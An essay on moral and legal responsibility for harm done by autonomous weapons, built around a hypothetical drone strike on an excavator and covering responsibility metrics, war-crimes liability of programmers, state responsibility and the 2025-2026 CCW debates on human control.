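When many people contribute to a bad result, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible. This is called the problem of many hands, and it is much older than autonomous weapons. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (2013) that armies already have a way of dealing with it, because the chain of command distributes responsibility. On this account, developers are responsible to the extent that a weapon's actions result from its hardware or software, and officials and officers are responsible to the extent that they enabled or constrained those actions. Commanders would be about as responsible for these weapons as they now are for soldiers, because they can limit the actions of both in similar ways.

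Schulzke proposes that investigators divide the blame between commanders and developers by how much each contributed. This is hard to do when the harm depended on both contributions together. The attack on the excavator required both the wrong labels and the lower threshold, so there is no meaningful way to say what percentage each contributed.

Psychologists have used a measure of responsibility that does not divide a fixed total among the people involved. Douer and Meyer (2018) describe it in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* before proposing their own. Each person scores 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for that person's choice to decide the outcome. If the choice already decided the outcome, *N* is 0 and the score is 1.

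| Person | Could they alone have prevented the attack by choosing differently? | Score | What they knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer of the labelling guide | Yes | 1 | That the labels would train a weapon, but not that the rule covered excavators |
| Each of the three labellers | No, because the other two made the same mistake | 1/2 | That the pictures showed excavators, but not what they were for |
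| Procurement officer | Yes | 1 | That the drone would flag more civilian vehicles |
| Programmer | Yes | 1 | The same, and the test results |
| Commander | Yes | 1 | That rescuers might be at work, but not that anyone had lowered the threshold |

The diffusion argument depends on the premise that no single person could have prevented the result. In this case, each person except the labellers could have. The scores can add up to 5.5 because one person's responsibility needn't reduce another's. If a pharmacist dispenses the wrong drug and a nurse gives it without reading the label, we don't say that each is half to blame for the patient's death.

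The scores measure only causal responsibility, and a high one doesn't prove fault. The commander scores 1 because he launched the drone, and he would score 1 even if nobody could have known that rescuers were there. The last column is needed to judge blame. The procurement officer asked for more attacks, knowing that this would put civilians at greater risk. The labellers could see that they were looking at excavators, but they were following the guide's instructions on what to write, and nobody had told them that their answers would train a weapon.

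Miller (2025) divides responsibility in a similar way. He argues that politicians and commanders who deploy an unpredictable weapon are morally responsible for the harm it does if they knew, or should have known, how unpredictable it was. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had this information are jointly responsible with them. Miller therefore denies that there is a gap in moral responsibility, although he thinks there may be a legal or regulatory gap. On his account, the programmer is responsible along with the officer and the commander, but the labellers probably aren't.

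Some philosophers go further and say that artificial intelligence creates an abundance of responsibility, because so many people are responsible for the harm it causes. That seems right about the excavator, but in practice people may take less care when they know that others are also responsible. Asaro says that commanders feel less responsible for a system's behaviour as it becomes less predictable. If he is right, commanders may ask fewer questions before launch, even though they are just as responsible as before.

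### Blaming the company

A manufacturer may have known enough as a whole even if no single employee did. Taylor (2021), in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, considers whether governments, armed forces and developers might be responsible as groups for autonomous weapons. He thinks the organisations that design and develop the weapons are the most promising candidates, because each might count, as a whole, as having control over the outcome.

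Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that, to be responsible, a group must face a morally significant choice, be able to understand the options and get evidence about them, and have the control needed to choose. The manufacturer arguably met all three requirements when it decided to deliver the drone. The labellers knew that the pictures showed excavators, and the programmer knew what the labels were for. Neither knew both facts, but the company had people who could have put them together, and it could have refused to ship the drone until they did.

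This is an advantage over looking only at individuals. A company can also do things that a labeller can't, such as paying compensation or recalling every drone with the faulty classifier. But the company controlled only the product and not the attack, since it knew nothing about the town or the rescue workers. It may also have changed owners or gone out of business in the two years since delivery.

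It is less clear that the companies, contractors and armed forces together form a single responsible group. They have different aims, and some contributors don't know what the others are doing. Blaming them all collectively would be unfair to a labeller who never shared the project's purpose. In a later article, *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Taylor himself concludes that collective responsibility will be of limited use in closing the responsibility gap. Either the models of collective responsibility don't fit the case, or the group is responsible in a way that leaves many of the gap's usual problems unsolved. For example, a victim's family might accept that a consortium was responsible and still feel that nobody had answered for the death.

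Wood (2024) argues in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* that looking for a group to hold responsible is mostly unnecessary, because in almost all cases some person is obviously responsible for deciding to deploy the weapon and for everything that follows. Filler (2026) likewise wants the moral burden to stay with the people who decide when and how to use force, in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*.

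They are right that someone always has to answer for the launch. The commander sent a drone to a place where rescuers were likely to be working, and he can't excuse that by blaming the labels. But holding him responsible for "everything that follows" goes too far. He had good reason to think the drone ignored excavators if the manufacturer had reported that it did so in tests, and making him answer for the labelling guide would excuse its author.

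### Accepting responsibility in advance

Another reply asks people to accept responsibility voluntarily, before anything goes wrong. Its defenders admit that no designer or commander can foresee everything an autonomous weapon might do, so it would be unfair to impose responsibility for all of it. Anyone who designs, develops or uses the weapon would instead make a "moral gambit", hoping that nothing unforeseen happens but agreeing to take the blame personally if it does. They would have to know the risks and be free to refuse, and their institutions would have to limit the dangers and keep good records.

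In a related proposal, someone in high office would accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapons do, in return for the prestige of the post. A defence minister could then be responsible for the excavator without having taken part in any decisions about it. This would at least give the public someone to blame. Defenders of the gambit reject the proposal because it would make the minister a scapegoat. They want responsibility to rest on what people intended, knew and did.

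Holding people responsible because they accepted the risk works fairly well for the programmer. If she understood how unreliable the classifier was and chose to release it with the lower threshold, she has little reason to object when others hold her responsible. It doesn't work for the labellers, who couldn't have accepted responsibility for attacks by a weapon they didn't know about. Telling them would have meant sharing the secret with every contractor. The commander could accept responsibility only if he was free to refuse the mission.

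Accepting blame also doesn't give anyone control. If the programmer had signed a promise to answer for every strike, the excavator would still have scored 0.8. The promise might have made her test more carefully, but any improvement in her control would then have come from the tests.

Supporters of the gambit would allow it only for weapons whose purpose is not to kill or permanently injure people. A drone that destroys empty vehicles might qualify, but one that hunts crewed tanks would be hard to defend this way.

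### The nearest person takes the blame

Sometimes the diffusion argument is about blame falling on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame for a complex system's failure. The operator protects the system and its makers much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Douer and Meyer use the term for people whom designers keep in the loop to deal with unexpected events, even though those people may be unable to cope with them.

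Operators don't always take all the blame. The Patriot crew who shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003 would have been the obvious people to blame, but neither the British nor the American investigators blamed them alone.

Douer and Meyer's own model measures how much an operator really contributes. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. The entropy of an outcome is H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where the sum runs over the outcome's possible values and *p* is the probability of each. Entropy is 0 bits for an outcome that is always the same and 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

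Let *Z* be whether the weapon attacks an object and *Y* be whether the software classifies the object as a target. The operator's share is

Resp(*Z*) = H(*Z* | *Y*) / H(*Z*)

The numerator is the uncertainty that remains about the attack once we know the software's classification. The share ranges from 0, when knowing the classification removes all uncertainty about the outcome, to 1, when it removes none.

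Suppose a version of the drone asks an operator to approve each attack, and also lets her order attacks on objects it hasn't flagged. It examines 200 objects and flags 100. She attacks 95 of the flagged objects and 5 of the others. Half of all the objects are attacked, so H(*Z*) is 1 bit. Once we know the software's classification, there is a 5% chance that she did the opposite, so

H(*Z* | *Y*) = −(0.05 × log₂ 0.05 + 0.95 × log₂ 0.95) ≈ 0.29 bits

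Her share is 0.29 / 1, or about 29%, although no attack happened without her decision. If she had gone against the software in only 1% of cases, her share would have been about 8%. Douer and Meyer find more generally that the human share is often low even when people perform major functions. They conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading, because the human may have very little effect on the outcome.

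The formula assigns the other 71% to the automation, which doesn't mean the designers have it, because the automation's output depends largely on what the camera sees. If a tank drives past instead of a tractor, the software's output changes even though no designer has done anything. For the jammed drone in the valley, the operator's share after launch is 0. It would still be 0 if the programmer had set the threshold by rolling dice, and nobody would say that she controlled the attacks in that case.

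This kind of calculation also leaves out the designers' choices. Their threshold is the same for all 200 objects, so it has an entropy of 0. If we applied the formula to the designers by measuring how much uncertainty about the drone's classification remains once we know what its sensors detected, their share would also be 0, because no uncertainty remains. The model measures what varies from one engagement to the next, whereas designers mostly settle things that stay the same, so a share of 0 doesn't show that the threshold was unimportant.

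A high share of causal responsibility doesn't prove control either. An operator who ignored the screen and decided by coin toss would have a share of 100%. A careful operator who checked every object herself would have a share of 0% if she and excellent software each identified every object correctly from separate evidence, because they would always agree. Douer and Meyer accurately describe the share as the human's unique contribution. They also say that meaningful control requires some causal responsibility, but the careful operator seems to be a counterexample.

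The model also assumes that conditions stay stable and that the operator knows how good the software is. The commander over the town didn't know about the lower threshold, so the second assumption would fail there too. Douer and Meyer present the model as a first step towards a fuller one and advise caution where its assumptions don't hold. It is probably most useful for comparing two designs, since an army could use it to spot when an operator has a large share of the duties but a very small share of the influence.

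### Whom people blame in experiments

Philosophers often assume that ordinary people would find it absurd to blame a machine. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested this with a story based on Sparrow's. They recruited 398 people online and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention check, answered too fast or weren't native speakers. Of these, 103 were in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany.

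In the story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. Roughly half the participants read that the pilot was an experienced human called Woods, while the others read that it was EMEX2, an autonomous system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were. Kneer and Christen asked about causal responsibility before moral responsibility to keep the two ideas apart.

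People judged the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the machine less morally responsible than the human pilot, with a moderate difference in the United States (0.62 standard deviations) and larger ones in Japan (0.80) and Germany (1.22). But they still blamed the machine, whose average responsibility rating was above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany and close to the middle in Japan.

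In Kneer and Christen's study, people blamed a general more when he had sent a machine than when he had sent a human pilot, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations depending on the country. They still held him less responsible than they held the human pilot in the other version. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings for pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the human team and the team with a machine. They write in one passage that people partly excuse humans higher up the chain of command when a machine is involved, but this conflicts with their finding that people blamed the general more in that case.

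People seem to move some of the blame from the pilot to the general and leave much of it with the machine, so these results don't support the idea that they see a responsibility gap and leave it unfilled. Danaher has warned that a desire to punish someone when nobody deserves it could lead people to target the wrong person, and that manufacturers could exploit this by encouraging people to blame the machine. The experiment makes that worry more credible because people blamed the machine without a manufacturer's encouragement.

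It provides little evidence about designers, however, because participants had no way to blame the programmer. Those who wanted to might have given the machine a high rating instead. The phrase about EMEX2 taking its own decisions may also have encouraged participants to treat it as a person. The victims were surrendering soldiers, so the results may not apply to rescue workers whom a drone has mistaken for a tank crew.

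More importantly, ratings like these measure whom people blame, and people can be wrong. Respondents could all blame the labellers for the excavator and not the procurement officer, even though the labellers didn't know what their pictures were for and the officer asked for the lower threshold after learning what it would do to civilians.

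## Whether a programmer can be guilty of a war crime

Unlike survey respondents assigning blame, a criminal court has to establish that a particular person committed a particular crime. To convict the programmer who lowered the drone's threshold before it bombed the excavator, a court would need proof of a prohibited act, a causal link between her work and the attack, and a guilty state of mind. All three are hard to prove against a designer, sometimes for reasons unrelated to how much control she had.

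### What a prosecutor has to prove

War crimes are serious violations of international humanitarian law for which courts can punish individuals. The most relevant one here is attacking civilians. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a SIPRI study (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), compares how two treaties define this crime. Under Additional Protocol I, the attack must kill or injure civilians. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), directing an attack against civilians is a war crime even if it harms nobody.

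Bo and colleagues think that the obscure workings of autonomous weapons could make it harder to prove that an attack caused the deaths. That seems unlikely in the excavator case, because nobody doubts that the bomb killed the driver and the two rescue workers. But under either treaty, a prosecutor would also have to prove that the programmer's work led to the dropping of the bomb, and that would be difficult.

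The treaties also differ on the state of mind they require.

| State of mind | What it would mean for the programmer | Is it enough for a war crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | She programs the drone to attack buses because she wants to kill the passengers | Yes, under both treaties |
| Indirect intent | She only wants to destroy tanks but is practically certain that the drone will also attack civilians | Yes, under both treaties |
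| Recklessness | She sees a serious risk to civilians and takes it without justification | Usually accepted under Additional Protocol I, disputed under the Rome Statute |
| Negligence | She misses a risk that a careful programmer would have noticed | No, under either treaty, though some countries punish some negligent war crimes |

A programmer who intentionally used a weapon's code to kill civilians would be guilty of an ordinary crime, though the method would be unusual. Such cases are probably rare, partly because, as Winter's *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons* (2021) points out, programmers work in teams and colleagues would be likely to notice. Most real cases would involve recklessness or negligence, so liability would often depend on whether recklessness is enough. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*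 (2025) treats the question as settled at the ICC, which declined in its Katanga case to extend liability to people who merely foresee a risk and accept it. Bo and colleagues describe the question as still open.

A threshold makes it hard to tell recklessness from indirect intent. At the stricter setting in the valley, about 12% of the vehicles the drones flagged were civilian. If mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty attacks hits a civilian vehicle is 1 − 0.88⁵⁰, or more than 99%. The programmer could be practically certain that the drones will hit civilians during the campaign, while thinking it unlikely in any particular attack. A prosecutor would stress the campaign to show indirect intent, and a defence lawyer would respond by stressing the low risk in each attack.

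The defence would probably win at the ICC. In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Gaeta (2024) interprets the court's rules as requiring that a person intend the attack and know that its target is civilian. But she adds that someone who keeps using a weapon after it has mistakenly attacked civilians might have the necessary intent.

Many soldiers who kill civilians by mistake also escape conviction because they lacked intent. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* acknowledges this existing accountability gap but argues against treating it as inevitable.

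### Which failures count as the programmer's

Marta Bo, who led the SIPRI study, asks in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024) whether a programmer could be guilty of a crime as its perpetrator, not just as an accomplice. She considers self-driving cars alongside autonomous weapons because both use object-recognition software and can kill people by mistake.

Bo asks whether the programmer could have understood and foreseen the risk that led to the harm, and whether preventing that risk was one of the programmer's "functional obligations", the duties that came with the role. If both are true, the risk was in principle under the programmer's control. Bo then sorts the ways an autonomous system can fail.

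| What went wrong | Bo's view of the programmer's position |
|---|---|
| A badly designed algorithm misidentified an object or wrongly predicted someone's behaviour | She could be criminally responsible |
| Someone labelled the training data wrongly | Arguably outside her control if she couldn't foresee the mistake, though someone else may be responsible |
| The system learned something harmful from unlabelled data or data collected during use | It depends on whether she could have foreseen that particular risk |
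| A poor display kept the user from stepping in | Arguably outside her control, because designing displays isn't part of her role |
| The user failed to take over | The user may be responsible, unless the display or excessive trust in the machine explains the failure |
| An enemy hacked the system or disguised a target | It depends on whether she could have foreseen the attack and protected against it |
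| Communications failed | Probably outside her control |
| The enemy changed tactics, so the training data no longer matched the battlefield | Possibly outside her control, because such changes are hard to foresee |

The conclusion about labels matters most for data curators. *Are programmers in or 'out of' control?* (Bo, 2022), an earlier version of the chapter, gives the example of an outside company that labels the data badly, which the programmer arguably couldn't foresee. On this view, much of what determines whom a learned classifier puts at risk is outside the control of the person who trained it.

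This seems too generous to programmers. The programmer may not know that someone has labelled excavators as armoured vehicles, but any competent programmer knows that labels contain mistakes and can check a sample. Bo allows that programmers may one day know enough about their data to owe a duty of care over it, but assumes that they don't yet. That assumption is doubtful, since she cites a 2021 UNIDIR report on how bad data can cause military systems to fail. She also classes deep learning as learning from unlabelled data, but engineers often train deep networks on labelled pictures, so one classifier can fall into two of her categories.

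If the programmer didn't control the labels, it's hard to say who did. The labellers couldn't foresee an attack, and the guide's writer hadn't noticed that its rule about tracks covered excavators. Under Bo's tests, the risk may have been outside everyone's control, even though one person could have removed it by rewriting a line of the guide.

The test of functions also gives companies an incentive to divide up the work so that nobody has the duty to compare the labels with the law. Nobody could then fail in that duty, which would reduce employees' legal exposure. An army could prevent this by requiring the manufacturer to name an engineer who must check the labels. That engineer would have the duty, and a good reason to learn about the risk.

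The prosecution has a better case on the threshold. Setting it was the programmer's job, and she warned the customer that lowering it would increase false alarms. She foresaw the risk that the drone would attack more civilian vehicles, but not that it would attack excavators because of a mistake in a labelling guide. Whether she foresaw the risk that led to the deaths therefore depends on which description of it one uses. The first seems fairer, because she could know that civilians were in more danger without knowing which ones.

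Bo notes that programmers of weapons may be more involved in their use than programmers of cars, for instance if they adjust target settings during an operation. If the brigade near the shelled town had asked the programmer to lower the threshold that morning and told her that rescuers were at work, she would have foreseen a danger to particular people, and her position would have been much closer to the commander's.

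### The Uber crash

Bo begins her chapter with a case in which investigators had to consider both the user and the developer. In March 2018, a Volvo being used to test Uber's self-driving software killed a pedestrian crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was allegedly streaming television on her phone. The authorities dropped their criminal investigation of Uber in March 2019. In November 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board found failings by both Vasquez and Uber. In August 2020, a grand jury indicted Vasquez over the death.

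Bo thinks this shows a tendency to hold users responsible and overlook developers. Gaeta describes a second case that fits the pattern. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light at high speed near Los Angeles and killed two people in another car. A court convicted the driver, who received probation. Tesla sells Autopilot as driver assistance and tells drivers to stay alert, so it seems to have made no difference to the driver's guilt that software was steering.

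Two cases are too few to show how courts generally treat developers. A prosecutor can drop a case because the evidence is weak or it's unclear which employee to charge, so the end of the Uber investigation doesn't show that the company's engineers lacked control over the car's behaviour.

The comparison also fails because the crimes require different states of mind. Many countries punish people who kill through negligence on the road, but negligence isn't enough for a war crime under either treaty. So an engineer whose careless work causes a car to hit a pedestrian could be guilty of a crime, but if equally careless work caused a drone to bomb a rescuer, she could not be guilty of a war crime, though she might have broken an ordinary national law.

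The jammed drone over the valley had no equivalent of a safety driver. If such a drone attacked unlawfully, investigators who followed the same pattern would probably turn to the commander, who at least chose to launch it.

### Making causation part of control

Lawyers often begin with the "but for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the accused person's act. It works well when someone points a gun and pulls the trigger. With an autonomous weapon it includes far too many people, because the excavator's driver would also have survived if the people who labelled the training data had not done their work.

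Bo therefore draws on theories that narrow the test. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal laws, reckless or negligent people are generally treated as causing a harm if it falls within the risk they knew or should have known about. Under some German theories, the test is whether the person created or increased a risk that the law was meant to prevent. Another theory, developed for international crimes, limits causation to dangers that people create through their own activity and have the power to avoid.

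Bo uses these theories to adapt Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition into a definition of meaningful human control for criminal law. Under her definition, someone involved in designing or using the system must be able to foresee the risk of a crime, and that risk must fall within the person's function. Programmers who meet these requirements have the control needed for criminal responsibility, but they must also have had the necessary state of mind.

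This definition is more useful to a court than most definitions of meaningful human control, because lawyers can collect evidence about what someone knew and what their job was. But like other definitions that include accountability, it can't be used as independent proof that the programmer was responsible.

It also changes what people control. Suppose a lifeguard reads a novel while a swimmer drowns. She may well be guilty of a crime, because she could have foreseen the danger and it was her job to prevent it. But she didn't control the swimmer or the sea. Similarly, the programmer can control a risk, in Bo's sense, without deciding whether the drone bombs a particular excavator.

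### Work done before the war

A war crime must take place during an armed conflict and be connected to it. In an article that Bo and colleagues draw on, McFarland and Tim McCormack raised the problem that if a programmer finishes her work before the conflict begins, it may be hard to show that her conduct was part of it. Gaeta goes further and concludes that programmers in principle can't be responsible for war crimes when the weapon fails, because they usually work in peacetime, without any particular conflict in mind. She says this is true of makers of any kind of weapon.

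Bo replies that programmers may write or update software during the war. This is a good answer for those cases, which may become common as armies update drones in the field. She also suggests that a programmer's control continues after the programming is finished, because the programmer's decisions take effect when the weapon attacks. This is less convincing. An engineer who sealed a thermostat at the factory isn't still doing anything when it heats a room years later.

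Suppose one programmer sets the drone's threshold in March, an invasion begins in June, and a colleague sets the same threshold for another batch in October. Both programmers have the same knowledge and the same influence over later attacks. A prosecutor can connect the colleague's work to the war quite easily but may be unable to connect the first programmer's work to it at all. The dates would put the two in very different legal positions even though their degree of control is the same.

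In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, Lubin (2025) treats this as part of a wider gap in international law. Philosophers and theologians have proposed adding rules on just preparation for war, or *jus ante bellum*, to the familiar rules on starting and fighting one. Lubin wants international law to develop in the same direction because contractors and military planners can shape a conflict long before it begins.

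Gaeta suggests a narrower solution based on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. If courts decided that this duty also bound the individuals involved, someone who seriously neglected it could be criminally responsible without having taken part in any war. Gaeta presents this as an idea that lawyers still have to examine. It would fit the officials who review weapons better than the programmer, who may never have seen the review.

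### Who carries out the attack

According to Gaeta, the person who uses an autonomous weapon carries out the attack, even though an algorithm selects the target. She treats it like any other weapon. If a faulty shell goes astray and lands on a house, the gunner has still carried out an attack. A court would consider the fault when deciding what the gunner intended or knew, but the fault doesn't make the attack someone else's act.

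This seems right, and it means that the commander, not the programmer, attacked the excavator, although he had never heard of it and may not be guilty of any crime. To convict the programmer, a prosecutor would have to argue that she committed the crime through the commander or helped him commit it.

The Rome Statute allows a court to convict someone who commits a crime through another person, even if that person is innocent. Winter thinks this could apply to a programmer who deliberately corrupted a weapon and let an unsuspecting soldier use it. It wouldn't apply to a programmer who wanted the weapon to work properly.

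Bo and colleagues think that aiding and abetting is the more suitable charge for developers, because a helper can be far from the crime in time and place. But the help must have a substantial effect, and the programmer would have to know about the armed conflict and that her work would assist a war crime. The Rome Statute also requires her to have acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. The programmer lowered the threshold so that the drone would destroy more tanks, so she had no such purpose. If the commander honestly believed that the drone would attack only tanks, there may also have been no crime for her to assist.

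Winter accepts that these charges would rarely succeed and argues that joint criminal enterprise could instead apply to software developers in certain contexts. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed this doctrine to convict people who share a common criminal purpose. It might cover a company that knowingly supplied a militia attacking villages, but it would not easily cover the excavator case, because the programmer and the army shared the lawful aim of destroying enemy tanks.

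Winter also argues that criminal responsibility should move to developers as they gain influence over weapons and soldiers lose it. This shift is a reason to investigate developers more closely, but influence doesn't establish guilt, because an honest programmer and a malicious one may have the same influence over a weapon.

### What the state answers for

A state can be responsible for an attack even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Gaeta argues that any attack by the armed forces is legally the state's act, whatever weapon they use, because the armed forces are part of the state. Additional Protocol I likewise makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces".

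Gaeta is answering Berenice Boutin, who argued in 2023 that when nobody can intervene, the link between a person's conduct and the weapon's behaviour may be too weak for the result to count as the state's act. Boutin proposes treating the weapon as acting under the state's direction and control. Gaeta replies that the law doesn't require a causal link at this stage, only that people acting for the state deployed the weapon. She also points out that when an operator has only a limited ability to stop the weapon, Boutin finds the link sufficient because political and military leaders authorised the weapon and set its parameters. Leaders do the same for a weapon that nobody can stop, so it's hard to see why the link should disappear.

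The state must also have broken a rule. Some lawyers think an honest and reasonable mistake about a target doesn't break the rules on attacks, while Gaeta thinks such a mistake can still break many of them. If she is right, the state could owe compensation for the excavator's driver even though everyone involved acted in good faith.

Bo and colleagues say that a state could also be responsible if its agents break any applicable rule of humanitarian law while developing an autonomous weapon. If a state bound by Additional Protocol I bought the drone without any legal review, it would have broken its duty under Article 36 on the day it adopted the weapon, even if the drone never hit a civilian. A state that reviewed the drone but never checked how it would treat construction machinery might also have broken that duty, depending on how thorough a review has to be.

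This duty matters because, as Sari and Evans point out in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, companies aren't bound to ensure that their products comply with the law of armed conflict. The contractor who wrote the labelling guide may therefore have broken no rule of that law. The state must still carry out its own review, and it can write requirements for labels and testing into the contract.

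*War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) proposes holding states accountable for serious harm in war even when nobody is criminally liable, such as when an autonomous weapon sinks a cruise ship but nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation. Under this proposal, the excavator driver's family wouldn't have to prove what the programmer had been thinking, but they might never learn who had made the mistake. Investigators could sometimes find out from the weapon's digital logs, as Bo and colleagues suggest, if the state had kept them and would share them.

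### Control or carelessness

A conviction would be evidence of control only for some crimes. If the programmer had secretly trained the drone to attack buses in order to kill the passengers, her guilt would rest on having used the weapon and the unsuspecting commander to kill them. Although she wouldn't have chosen which bus the drone hit, the attack would have followed her plan, and she could reasonably be said to have had a good deal of control over the killing.

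A conviction for recklessness would show only that she controlled how dangerous the drone was, not that she controlled what it attacked. The court would have found that she knew about a danger and could have reduced it, perhaps by refusing to lower the threshold.

A person can be guilty of negligence without having controlled the outcome. A mechanic who forgets to tighten the nuts on a car's wheel may be guilty of a crime if the wheel comes off and someone dies. He would be charged with failing to do his job properly. If a national court convicted the programmer because she hadn't tested the drone on construction machinery, it would be punishing the same kind of failure.

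An acquittal for a war crime is poor evidence that a programmer lacked control over a weapon. A programmer who deliberately designed a weapon to kill civilians might escape conviction because she finished her work before the war, even though the weapon did exactly what she wanted.

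## What states and suppliers accept as control at the design stage

Criminal courts judge a programmer's work only after an attack has gone wrong, but governments can set rules for it beforehand. They have discussed doing so for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, an expert group worked out what rules on lethal autonomous weapons might contain.

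The group's members argued at length over wording that bears on whether designing a weapon counts as controlling it, and several governments explained how far they would count engineers' decisions as control. The group never directly answered the question.

### The draft of December 2025

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, describes an autonomous weapon in much the usual way and adds that a weapon still fits the description if an operator has set the parameters of its targets. The brigade therefore couldn't use its drone's target profile to argue that the rules don't cover the drone. But the description determines only which weapons the rules cover, so the brigade could still argue that people had controlled an autonomous weapon by choosing its parameters.

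The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the weapon's use and effects lawful. The group uses this phrase in place of "meaningful human control". States should ensure such judgement and control through five kinds of measures, among others. For the drone in the valley, different people would carry out these measures.

| Measure | What designers could do | What users would have to do |
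|---|---|---|
| A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command | Tell the commander how the drone behaves | Make the assessment |
| Those responsible for its use can anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting targets, time, area and number of engagements | Provide test results and settings, and fit only four bombs | Choose limits that suit the valley |
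| The weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters by itself | Nearly everything, by locking those parts of the software | Avoid overriding the lock |
| Someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or it destroys or disables itself | Build the switch and the timer | Use the switch, if the radio works |
| The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects | Write the boundary rule and train the classifier | Draw the boundary and find out who is inside it |

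Most of these measures concern use. The deactivation measure comes closest to letting design replace a person. The draft joins its two options with "and/or", so a state could rely on a timer and give nobody a way to stop the weapon. The drone's two-hour limit would arguably have satisfied this measure even after the enemy jammed the radio, though it did not prevent an attack eighty minutes into the flight.

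Another paragraph explicitly provides that people "must" take all the prohibitions, requirements and measures into account in design, development and use. Taking something into account is a weak duty, but it has practical consequences. For instance, if the commander is supposed to limit the number of engagements, the programmer has to consider giving him a setting for that, and her work then supports his control.

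Under the draft's most ambiguous sentence, states should ensure judgement and control "across the lifecycle" of the weapon. This could mean that people must exercise both at every stage, or that the stages together must provide enough, in which case very good design might make up for weak control in use. It fits the rest of the draft better to read control at the design stage as adding to control in use, not replacing it. The sentence belongs to a list of measures "in addition to their legal obligations", and a separate measure requires that the people responsible for the weapon's use can control its effects. It is also hard to see how a programmer could exercise judgement appropriate to the context of an attack three years before anyone knows that context.

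Two other items in that list would have applied to the drone that bombed the excavator. States should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon selects targets, which surely includes lowering its threshold from 0.9 to 0.7. They should also prevent and reduce unintended bias "as much as possible", including bias in datasets. The labelling guide's rule about tracks produced such a bias, which would have been easy to correct. But both items are recommendations, so an army that ignored them would have broken the law only if an existing duty required the same thing.

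The draft also told states to preserve judgement and control without making clear that weapons which inherently lack them should be illegal, as Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026). An explicit ban would give engineers a reason to abandon some designs altogether. The draft did prohibit using a weapon whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires, which would rule out some of the same weapons, but only case by case.

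### Control "directly or indirectly"

During the group's last week of talks, which began on 31 August 2026, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a compromise. It would allow people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects of the attack that using the weapon would be lawful. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the debate that followed, which is probably the clearest official discussion of whether earlier decisions can provide enough control.

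Israel went furthest towards accepting design as human control. Its delegate said that people might exercise judgement through system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon, without supervising it continuously. Israel objected to the chair's proviso because the wording might require a human determination for each use. It preferred to say that people exercise control directly or indirectly, provided that the weapon's use will comply with humanitarian law.

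Israel's wording makes control depend on the legal result. Suppose two brigades launch identical drones with equal care, and each drone bombs a tank beside a barn. One barn is empty and the other shelters forty people, so the first attack is lawful and the second isn't. Read literally, the proposal implies that people controlled only the first attack, although the designers and brigades did the same things in both cases. Israel's list is more reasonable because it includes planning and activation as well as design. Its delegate didn't claim that good engineering would be enough if the commander gave no thought to the mission.

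Norway agreed that control need not be constant or direct, and that people can contribute to it at different stages of a weapon's life. But its delegate thought a judgement made before activation would not always be enough, because attackers must take constant care to spare civilians and reassess the attack when circumstances change. If the law requires people to make a judgement at some point, they must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point.

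Pakistan saw a loophole in the chair's proviso. A state could satisfy the rule by deciding in good faith that a weapon's use would be lawful, even if it could not then restrain the weapon. The delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from the capacity to act.

This distinction is useful for judging designers. The commander may have thought hard about the valley before he launched the drone, but after the jamming nobody could act on a new judgement. This was largely because the designers chose a radio that the enemy could jam and let the drone go on attacking without it. Designers can therefore determine how much control a user will have without exercising any control over the particular attack.

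Other governments worried that requiring such a capacity throughout a mission would be impractical. Singapore's delegate said that nobody could intervene meaningfully when an air-defence weapon has only seconds to stop an incoming threat. Finland's delegate pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, and that an autonomous weapon's onboard software can abort an attack at any point during the authorised operation. This is an advantage over an artillery shell, but the drone's software can abort only for reasons that someone built into it, so it can't replace a commander who has just learned that families have moved into the barn.

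The ICRC accepted that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon. It said that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, and that the listed measures are a minimum. By that standard, the drone's designers would have to give the commander the means to limit its effects, but he would still have to set those limits for the valley.

### Whose control, and whose judgement

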